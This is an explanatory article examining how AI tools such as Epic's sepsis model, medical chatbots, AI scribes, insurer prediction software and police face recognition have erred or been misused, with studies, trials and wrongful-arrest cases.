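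In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explained the gap between the two AUCs. Epic had counted cases as sepsis if hospitals billed them as sepsis, and had dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. Singh thought Epic had chosen a definition of little use to patients, though he didn't accuse it of a mistake in its analysis.

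The timing matters because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score enough to trigger an alert at 10:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 14:00. The model would be credited with predicting sepsis nearly four hours early, even though the doctor suspected it before the alert.

In later research at Michigan, the model did no better than a coin toss when it used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in a news release quoted by HealthITAnalytics that some of the model's data probably reflects clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

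Epic replied to the 2021 study that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more sepsis cases, and the model was already missing two in three.

### The same alert when COVID-19 arrived

In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined whether other hospitals had the same problem, comparing alerts three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with alerts three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day.

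This looks like distribution shift, since nobody had COVID-19 when Epic trained the model. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21% partly because hospitals cancelled operations, and the patients who stayed away were healthier than average. But their absence can't explain why the total number of alerts also rose. The extra alerts must have come from patients who were sicker, or whose illness resembled sepsis in the data the model used.

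The researchers didn't measure how many of the extra alerts were wrong. Even correct alerts might not have helped, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis mainly for bacterial infections, and COVID-19 is caused by a virus.

### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision rules, much like the model in the bail study, and hospitals can tune it using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. They set the alert threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it scored.

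| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Base rate of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over clinicians, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7% to 14% on the same patients. The new version also still performs well when compared with the moment clinicians first acted, which was the old version's main weakness.

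However, between 74% and 87% of its alerts are still false, and results vary a lot between hospitals. MetroHealth has the highest AUC but a lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis is less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If a hospital like Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases had already met the criteria by then. Catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

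A sepsis alert that comes a few hours early could save lives. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Wong and colleagues cite research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in deaths. But they did not measure whether fewer patients died after hospitals adopted the new version of Epic's model. Epic told them that 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one.

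### X-rays that gave away the hospital

A model can also do well on a test by using a shortcut, a pattern that accompanies the disease in the training data but has no medical connection to it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found one in a type of image model then common in research. They trained the model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana.

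Pneumonia appeared in 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but in about 1% of the NIH's. As a result, 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, while 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would score 0.86 without using any information about the lungs.

An image model could easily learn that rule. When the researchers trained one to identify which hospital an image came from, it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The markers that label the left and right sides of the body were among the features that revealed the hospital.

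The researchers then built sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new images from its own hospitals. When pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the other, the model scored higher on images from its own hospitals, but not on those from Indiana.

The model had still learned something about pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.81 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.73 on the NIH's alone, so the 0.82 in Indiana was in line with its performance at a single hospital. The 0.93 that a buyer would have seen first was misleading.

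Developers can catch this kind of shortcut by testing a model on images from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Image AI can also pass harder tests, as the Swedish breast-screening trial showed.

### What people tell a chatbot

Chatbots for the public depend on patients to describe the problem and understand the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the February 2026 study that John Whyte of the AMA raised against the JAMA article, examined this step. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK short medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

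The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three. The researchers also gave each LLM the full scenarios without a person involved.

| A relevant condition was named by | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
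|---|---|---|---|
| The LLM, given the full scenario | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| The LLM, in conversation with a participant | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| The participant, in the final answer | under 35% | under 35% | under 35% |

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those 16. The LLMs also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

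Participants also had trouble picking out the correct suggestions. The LLMs suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, so participants were hardly better at choosing from the suggestions than someone picking at random.

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people using LLMs. All the groups identified the right next step about 43% of the time. The LLMs alone identified it only 56% of the time, so many people would have got the wrong advice even with perfect communication.

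Emanuel and Baker-Butler objected that the participants were describing symptoms they didn't have. That probably hurt the LLM groups, because someone in pain is more likely to mention how bad it is. But the control group worked from the same scenarios and did better. The objection could explain some of the drop from 95% to 66%, but it explains much less of the drop after the LLM had named the right condition.

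Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with LLMs playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the human participants, and had difficulty with different scenarios. This is a reason for caution about the results for MIRA, the AI agent that questioned another AI program instead of patients. Newer models may be better at getting missing details from patients, but tests with simulated patients are a poor way to measure this.

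### Errors in AI-written notes

AI scribes have a simpler job, because the LLM only has to write up a consultation that has already taken place. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Elham Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians compare 450 notes, written by LLMs of the GPT-4 generation, with the transcripts they were based on.

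The LLMs invented something in 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences they wrote, and a note had about 29 sentences on average. The clinicians considered 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, or about one serious invention for every five notes.

Omissions were more common. The notes left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. About a sixth of those omissions were serious, which works out to roughly two serious omissions for every three notes. Omissions may also be harder to catch. A doctor who rereads a note can see a sentence that is wrong, but has to remember the conversation to notice that something is missing, and the next doctor to open the record wasn't part of that conversation.

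These figures are averages over 18 versions of the software, including early ones that the researchers later improved. With better instructions, the rate of serious errors fell below the rates that earlier studies found in notes written by people. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, a company that makes an AI scribe, so an independent test would be more convincing.

### The Kenyan trial

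None of these studies measured patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports one of the first large randomised trials of an LLM to do so. The trial took place in 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health in and around Nairobi. The staff were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do in richer countries.

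The tool, called AI Consult, used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. It read what the clinical officer typed into the patient's record and commented on the diagnosis and treatment without being asked. A green signal meant no problem, yellow a minor one and red a serious one. The officer could ignore any signal.

The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it. The officers saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers who didn't know which group a patient was in telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. A panel of Kenyan family doctors decided which cases met this definition.

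Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI (102 of 4,693) and 2.0% without it (94 of 4,654). But after adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.55 to 1.08, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The raw figures slightly favour ordinary care, while the adjusted figure favours AI. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly over clinics with different failure rates, as in the invented example below.

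| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |
| Without AI | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

AI does better in both clinics but worse in total because most of its patients are at Clinic A, where treatment fails more often in both groups. The real trial's patients were also split unevenly, with 1,088 in the AI group and 401 in the other at the Zimmerman clinic, but 90 and 585 at the Pipeline clinic. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the most likely reason is an uneven mix of clinics and clinical officers, which makes the adjusted figure the better guide.

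The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all 16.

### What the trial could and couldn't detect

The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that only gives advice. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large harm is unlikely but a modest benefit is quite possible.

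Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, affecting 17 patients without AI and 14 with it. A trial could need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in these outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The reviewers found no serious event that the AI had caused, but this trial could have been too small to detect a rare one.

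The clearest improvement was in the records. The panel reviewed 2,000 visits and gave higher ratings to the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. But the clinical officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may reflect better writing rather than better care.

The care the officers gave patients changed less. The trial found no clear difference in antibiotic use for fever, in malaria prescriptions, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Some of these comparisons were small (the one on fever covered 315 patients), so they could have missed real differences. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the LLM cost to run, but the $0.04 excludes setup and maintenance.

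Better advice might not lead to fewer failures, for several reasons. Many people who visit a primary care clinic would recover whatever the clinician did. Fourteen days is also too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, so the tool might help more in clinics with lower standards. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help with the tool but had no role in the trial.

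### The thousand red alerts

The tool could help only when clinical officers acted on its advice, so the panel also examined 1,000 of its red alerts. The panel rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The panel then judged that the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases, or 72%. Officers rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so they had followed it at least in part in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions.

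Agweyu and colleagues don't discuss the figure. One explanation that fits the numbers is that the panel usually thought officers had followed only part of good advice that they should have followed completely. If so, many patients in the AI group got only part of the possible benefit, and a trial in which officers followed the tool more closely might have had a better result. But the panel may have been judging from the written record, which wouldn't show every good reason for not following the advice, such as a patient being unable to afford a test.

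### When an insurer uses the prediction

AI also affects patients' health when insurers use it to decide what to pay for. The risk here is different, because an insurer can use an accurate prediction in a way that harms patients.

The best-known dispute is over nH Predict, software from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It estimates how long a patient leaving hospital will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre by comparing them with past patients. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. His family says that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home care while his doctors still thought he needed it, and that they had to pay for it themselves until he died.

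The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to overrule doctors, and that the software has an error rate of 90% because more than nine in ten of the refusals that patients appeal are reversed. That figure doesn't show how often the refusals are wrong, because only about 0.2% of patients appeal, according to the same lawsuit, and those with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to do so. Appeal records don't show how many of the other 99.8% were wrongly refused.

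Separately from the lawsuit, the health news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the software predicted. If that is right, even accurate predictions would have done little to protect patients. If the software correctly predicted that half of patients like Lokken would be ready to go home by day 17, a rule that ended payment that day would cut off the other half while they still needed care.

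A US Senate subcommittee, in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of its reviews in those years, but the timing doesn't prove that nH Predict caused the rise.

UnitedHealth says that it uses nH Predict as a guide to the care a patient may need, not to make coverage decisions, and that those decisions follow the rules of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let two go forward, including the claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contract by letting software do work that it had promised would be done by clinicians. He did not rule on whether that had happened. Medicare's 2024 guidance lets insurers use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but they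 can't end payment based on that prediction alone.

In January 2026 Medicare began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for treatments that Medicare thinks doctors overuse, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Medicare pays the companies a share of the money their refusals save.

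Critics say this way of paying companies rewards them for refusing care that patients need. The agency that runs Medicare replies that a licensed clinician must make every decision to refuse, that the rules on what Medicare covers haven't changed, and that a company's pay also depends on the quality of its reviews. The clinician is a safeguard only if they have the time and freedom to disagree, and they work for or with a company that earns more when care is refused.

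To find out who is right, Medicare would have to follow the patients whose requests the companies refused, and compare the health of patients in the six states with that of similar patients elsewhere. The savings can't settle the question, because refusing a useless operation saves as much money as refusing one that would have let the patient walk again.

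## How AI misidentifies people in policing

An accurate face search can still harm an innocent person if police misread the result. The software ranks faces by how closely they resemble the person on camera, and in a database of millions, some innocent people will be a close match. Most of the known wrongful arrests began when officers treated a resemblance as an identification.

### From a photograph to an arrest warrant

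A face search after a crime can lead to an arrest in seven steps.

1. An officer obtains an image of the unknown person, called the probe, often from a security camera.
2. The software finds the face and turns its features into a set of numbers, called a template.
3. It compares this template with the template of every photograph in the database, and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. It returns a candidate list of the faces with the highest scores.
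5. An officer looks through the list and chooses one person, or nobody.
6. Police may put that person's photograph in a line-up with photographs of people they know to be innocent, and ask a witness to pick out the culprit.
7. An officer asks a judge for an arrest warrant.

A threshold shortens the candidate list. In 2025, Grother, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests these algorithms, gave an example of eight candidates with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. An officer might review all eight without a threshold, but a threshold of 3.0 would leave only one.

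If police set no threshold, the software returns a list even when the culprit isn't in the database, and then everyone on the list is innocent. Many of the people at risk have never been arrested. Florida's face search system, FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including driving licence photographs, according to the complaint in *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), an ACLU of Florida lawsuit over a false match.

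### What a "93% match" means

The 93% is a similarity score on a scale that the developer chose. Some scales run from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns against reading any of these scores as the probability of a match.

A high face-match score doesn't show how likely the match is to be correct, because other people may score just as high. A man exactly as tall as the culprit, for example, is a 100% match on height, but so are thousands of other men. To work out the probability that a face match is correct, an investigator would need to know how many other people in the database score as high and how likely the culprit is to be in it. Even a certain identification would show only who was on camera, and that person may not be guilty.

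Suppose police search 10 million faces with software that wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. The search will return about 10 innocent people. If it also returns the culprit, there are 11 candidates, and all of them could have similarity scores above 93%. Before anyone considers other evidence, each candidate has about a 1 in 11 chance of being the culprit.

A formula in NIST (2022) gives the chance that a search returns at least one innocent person. With $N$ faces in the database and a false match rate of $f$ per comparison, it is

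$$1 - (1 - f)^N$$

which is 99.995% in this example. Some algorithms don't follow the formula, so it is only a guide to how errors grow with the size of a database. The result also depends heavily on $f$, as the table shows for a search of 10 million faces.

| False match rate per comparison | Innocent people returned, on average | Chance that a candidate is the culprit, if the culprit is in the database | The same chance, if the culprit is as likely to be missing as present |
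|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.001 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

These figures assume that the search always returns the culprit if they are in the database, and that every candidate returned is equally likely to be the culprit. With a good photograph, the culprit usually comes first on the list, so the top candidate deserves more suspicion than the others. The ranking is much less informative when the photograph is blurred.

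Other evidence can change the odds greatly. If the culprit must live near the crime scene and only one in 100 innocent candidates does, a candidate from the first row who lives nearby has about a 91% chance of being the culprit. But the evidence has to be independent of the person's face. In the next two cases, police had little or no such evidence, or had evidence suggesting the suspect was innocent.

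### Robert Dillon

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. Police eventually arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. This account is based on the allegations in Dillon's complaint, which are unproven.

The first chance to stop the mistake came before the search. The image was an officer's phone photo of security footage on a computer screen, and the man's face was turned away and partly in shadow. The sergeant who ran the search for the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office could have rejected the image as too poor. Instead, he told the investigating officer that the search had produced "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

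The investigating officer had the next chance to stop it. He phoned Dillon, who denied everything, said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The officer could have checked the footage for the scar. He also knew from the restaurant's manager that the man in the footage was a regular customer, which was unlikely for someone living 300 miles away.

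In January 2024 police showed the manager six photographs, and she said she was 100% sure that the man was Dillon. Police had a third chance to reconsider two days later, when a search of licence plate cameras found no trace of either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the time of the incident. Police never showed the photographs to the girl. They also didn't ask McDonald's for its mobile order records, although the man seems to have ordered through an app or online.

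A judge could have refused the warrant, but the application left out Dillon's denial, the distance to his home, the licence plate search and the manager's comment about a regular customer. Dillon spent a night in jail in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges in October. The people he is suing include Jacksonville's sheriff, who has said he "would probably kick" an officer out of his office for offering only a face match as grounds for arrest.

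### Why the witness agreed with the software

The manager's choice added little to the evidence the software's match had already provided against Dillon. The software had picked him out of millions of people because he resembled the man on camera. Police then chose five other photographs of people who resembled Dillon. Dillon was therefore likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up, even if he was innocent.

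A witness's choice from a line-up can be much weaker evidence when an innocent suspect would closely resemble the culprit. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a witness picks the culprit 80% of the time when he is in the line-up, and picks an ordinary innocent suspect 5% of the time. If a suspect starts with a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of being the culprit, being picked raises it to 62%. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, being picked raises the chance only to 12%.

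The witness can be honest and completely confident in both situations. According to the complaint, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo line-up in more than half of the known US wrongful arrests that followed a face search.

### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, someone used a fake US Army identity card to take thousands of dollars from banks in North Dakota. Police in Fargo ran a face search on the security footage and identified Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, according to FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. A detective compared the footage with her driving licence and social media photographs, according to Ground News' *AI Error Jails Innocent Grandmother for Months in North Dakota Fraud Case*.

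The detective's check had the same weakness as the line-up in Florida. The detective judged whether Lipps looked like the woman on camera, but the software had selected her because of that resemblance. It would have been better to check where she was on the days of the fraud.

US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after four children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before they took her to North Dakota, NewsTalk 98.7 reports. Authorities in Fargo could have stopped the case during those months by interviewing her and checking her answers. According to Gall (2026), police first interviewed her only after her lawyer found bank records showing she was buying things in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

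The case collapsed five days after that interview, and she left jail on Christmas Eve, 163 days after her arrest. Fargo's interim police chief later told A&E that "our initial investigation could have been more complete" and said the department had adopted a formal policy on face recognition.

### How many wrongful arrests there have been

Counts of known US wrongful arrests range from seven to 15, mainly because they were made at different times. An article by Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) gives at least seven, nearly all of Black people. ACLU of Georgia's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests* gives at least 14, and Dillon's complaint of June 2026 gives 15. The fifteenth is probably that of Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, who spent nearly three months in jail and whose case became public that month.

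Cases can take years to become public. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma arrested in June 2021, but her case wasn't public until April 2026. The complaint's list may already be out of date, because it doesn't name a Nebraska man arrested after an alleged false match in Kentucky, who is included in the AI Incident Database's *Wrongfully arrested individuals*.

The true number of wrongful arrests involving face recognition is unknown because defendants often don't know that police used it. AI Incident Database's *Police Use of Facial Recognition Software Causes Wrongful Arrests Without Defendant Knowledge* summarises a Washington Post investigation that found police hadn't told some of the people they arrested that they had used the software. An innocent person who pleads guilty to a minor charge may never be counted.

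Fifteen cases is a small number compared with the number of searches, which exceeds 8,000 a month in Florida's system alone. But these figures can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody has checked how many of the other searches led police to the wrong person. British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, but POST links the wrongful arrest of an Asian man two months later to face-search software.

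### Error rates by race and sex

The risk of a false match differs between groups. In NIST's test, algorithms searched border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 people born in four regions of the world. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women who weren't in the database produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women, and searches for West African women did so about 19 times as often. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

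The makeup of the database partly explains these differences. It contained more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had more potential lookalikes. But it contained fewer than half as many West African women as Eastern European women, so the higher rate for West African women arose despite its makeup. If most false matches are between people of the same group and sex, the rate per comparison was roughly 60 times as high for East Asian women, and 50 times as high for West African women, as for Eastern European women.

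Better cameras wouldn't remove this difference. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are good, which can happen if the training data included too few people from a group. Poor photography mainly causes the software to miss true matches instead, for example when the camera underexposes a dark-skinned face.

Britain published its own results in December 2025. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the algorithm, made by Cognitec, that police use to search the national database. The laboratory searched about 180,000 custody photographs for matches to photographs of 401 volunteers. The table shows how often a search for someone not in that collection returned a false match at a threshold of 0.8.

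| Person searched for | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Male | 1.5% |
| Female | 3.8% |
| Black male | 0.4% |
| Black female | 9.9% |

Black women account for most of the high misidentification rate among Black people. The rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 but 0.1% for those over 41. These errors harm people whose custody photographs are in the database, not the person on camera, whose race and sex they are likely to share.

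At a stricter threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches in the test, but it missed 8% of the people who were in the database. The miss rate was 13% for Black people, 9% for white people and 2% for Asian people.

### The threshold that British police rejected

In 2024, UK police leaders had to choose between more false facial recognition matches and more missed culprits. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the National Police Chiefs' Council learned of the technology's bias that September and raised the threshold for a possible match to reduce it. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change a month later.

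At the current rate of 25,000 searches a month, the stricter threshold would reduce the number of searches that return a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. Some of the lost leads would have been correct, particularly since true matches score lower when police search with a poor photograph. Others would have pointed to innocent people. These figures don't show how many leads were of each kind, or how many crimes went unsolved because of the stricter threshold.

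The Home Office and the council wouldn't tell the reporters what threshold police now use. But the Home Office has said that at the operational setting, the software returns the true match in over 99% of searches where there is one. In the laboratory's test, it did so in only about 92% of them at a threshold of 0.9, so police are almost certainly using a lower threshold, which produces more false matches.

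The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only about a week before publication, which it called "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Police were using version 5.5 of the software when version 5.9 was available, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, and Cognitec, the developer, says its upgrades have greatly reduced the bias.

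### What police gain from face search

The best current algorithms make very few mistakes on good photographs. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same volunteers. Across a range of thresholds, the algorithm found everyone in the database and produced no false matches for any group. A later British test of a live system, the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*, found no statistically significant differences between groups at two of three thresholds.

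Results from the US are similar. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people while giving false matches in one in 1,000 searches, which is about as good as the last row of the table for 10 million faces. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in NIST's latest tests on police mugshots, including a search of 12 million people. It also claimed a top-tier result for fairness in false matches, but this is the company's own summary.

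A perfect result on 180,000 photographs doesn't guarantee one on the 19 million in the police database. The Idemia test found no false matches in 3,914 searches for people who weren't in the collection, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,300. By NIST's formula, that rate could rise to about one in 13 in a database 100 times as large, although police could raise the threshold to compensate. The volunteers' photographs were also sharp and mostly well posed, unlike much security footage.

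Dillon's case shows that a good test score can do little to protect someone from being misidentified. Florida's system also uses Idemia algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, though perhaps an older version. If the culprit isn't in the database, no algorithm can find him, and one that searches without a minimum similarity score will still return the people who look most like him.

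The Metropolitan Police says face recognition has led to 1,300 arrests, Quinn reports. The figure doesn't show how many of these people were convicted, or how many police would have caught anyway. But without a face search, an investigation may depend on a witness's memory or an officer who thinks a face is familiar, and both can be wrong. Police also use face search to identify missing people and the dead, where a false match is less likely to put anyone in jail.

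Police could keep most of these benefits and still require evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face before they arrest anyone.

### Detroit's rules

Detroit adopted that requirement in 2024, in a settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020 and held for about 30 hours. Police there may not arrest someone based only on a face search, or only on a face search followed by a photo line-up. They also need independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime before they hold a line-up. The settlement requires training on the technology's errors and an audit of past cases in which police used a face search to get a warrant.

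The line-up rule matters most, because without it a witness may identify the person the software wrongly matched. Jacksonville Beach already had a written policy that search results were "strictly investigative leads" and that officers must make their own identification. But the policy didn't say what counted as confirmation, so an officer could treat a line-up as enough. Under Detroit's rules, police couldn't have shown Dillon's photograph to the manager until they had found other evidence connecting him to the restaurant.

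Rules like Detroit's would also have helped Lipps if police hadn't counted a detective's comparison of photographs as independent evidence. Indiana similarly bans arrests based only on a face recognition search and a line-up, and at least 20 US jurisdictions have banned police from using face recognition altogether.

### A false gun alert and an invented football match

Other police uses of AI have failed in similar ways. In October 2025, Omnilert software that looks for guns in school camera footage flagged a 16-year-old student who had been holding a crisp packet outside a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image and passed the alert to the school district's safety team, which saw that there was no gun and cancelled it. But the principal didn't know about the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for help.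 Armed officers then handcuffed and searched the student.

In Britain, an LLM error led a police intelligence report to mention a football match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that had never taken place. West Midlands Police used the report to support barring fans of Maccabi, an Israeli club, from a match in Birmingham in November 2025. The chief constable first told MPs that the force didn't use AI, but in January 2026 he admitted that the error came from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Anyone could have caught this mistake by looking up whether the two clubs had played, whereas detecting a false face match takes special skill.

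## How learning from human behaviour imports bias

Copilot made up a football match without copying a police officer's mistake, but many other AI errors began with people, because the training data records what people did. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses learns to predict what doctors will diagnose, which is the right answer only when the doctors are right. Collecting data from more people can help with face search's uneven error rates, but it doesn't help when those people all make the same mistake.

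### Random error and shared error

As an invented example, imagine assessors who mark job applications out of 100. On average each of them marks applicants from one group 4 points too low. Each also varies at random around that average, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The mean squared error, which is the average of the squared mistakes, has two parts:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{random scatter}^2 = 4^2 + 8^2 = 80$$

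A model trained on thousands of these marks learns to predict the average mark. The random scatter cancels out, so the model's mean squared error is about 16. The model is far more accurate than any one assessor, but it is exactly as biased if something in the application, such as a school or a turn of phrase, reveals the applicant's group.

The bias also matters more in close decisions once the model has removed the random variation in marks. If one assessor marks two equally good applicants, the one from the marked-down group still scores higher about 36% of the time by chance, but never does when the model marks them.

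Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, measured the gain in accuracy with real clinicians. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had read the personality test scores of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula to predict their ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. For 25 of the 29, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it copied. The typical correlation with the actual diagnosis was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas.

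A formula fitted to the average rating of all 29 psychologists did no better than the average itself, with a correlation of 0.33 compared with 0.35, because averaging had already removed most of the random error. A simple formula based on actual diagnoses reached 0.44 with the same test scores. Much of that gap probably comes from mistakes the psychologists shared. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning that a model of judges' decisions will repeat any misconception they share about a piece of information.

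### Spending in place of illness

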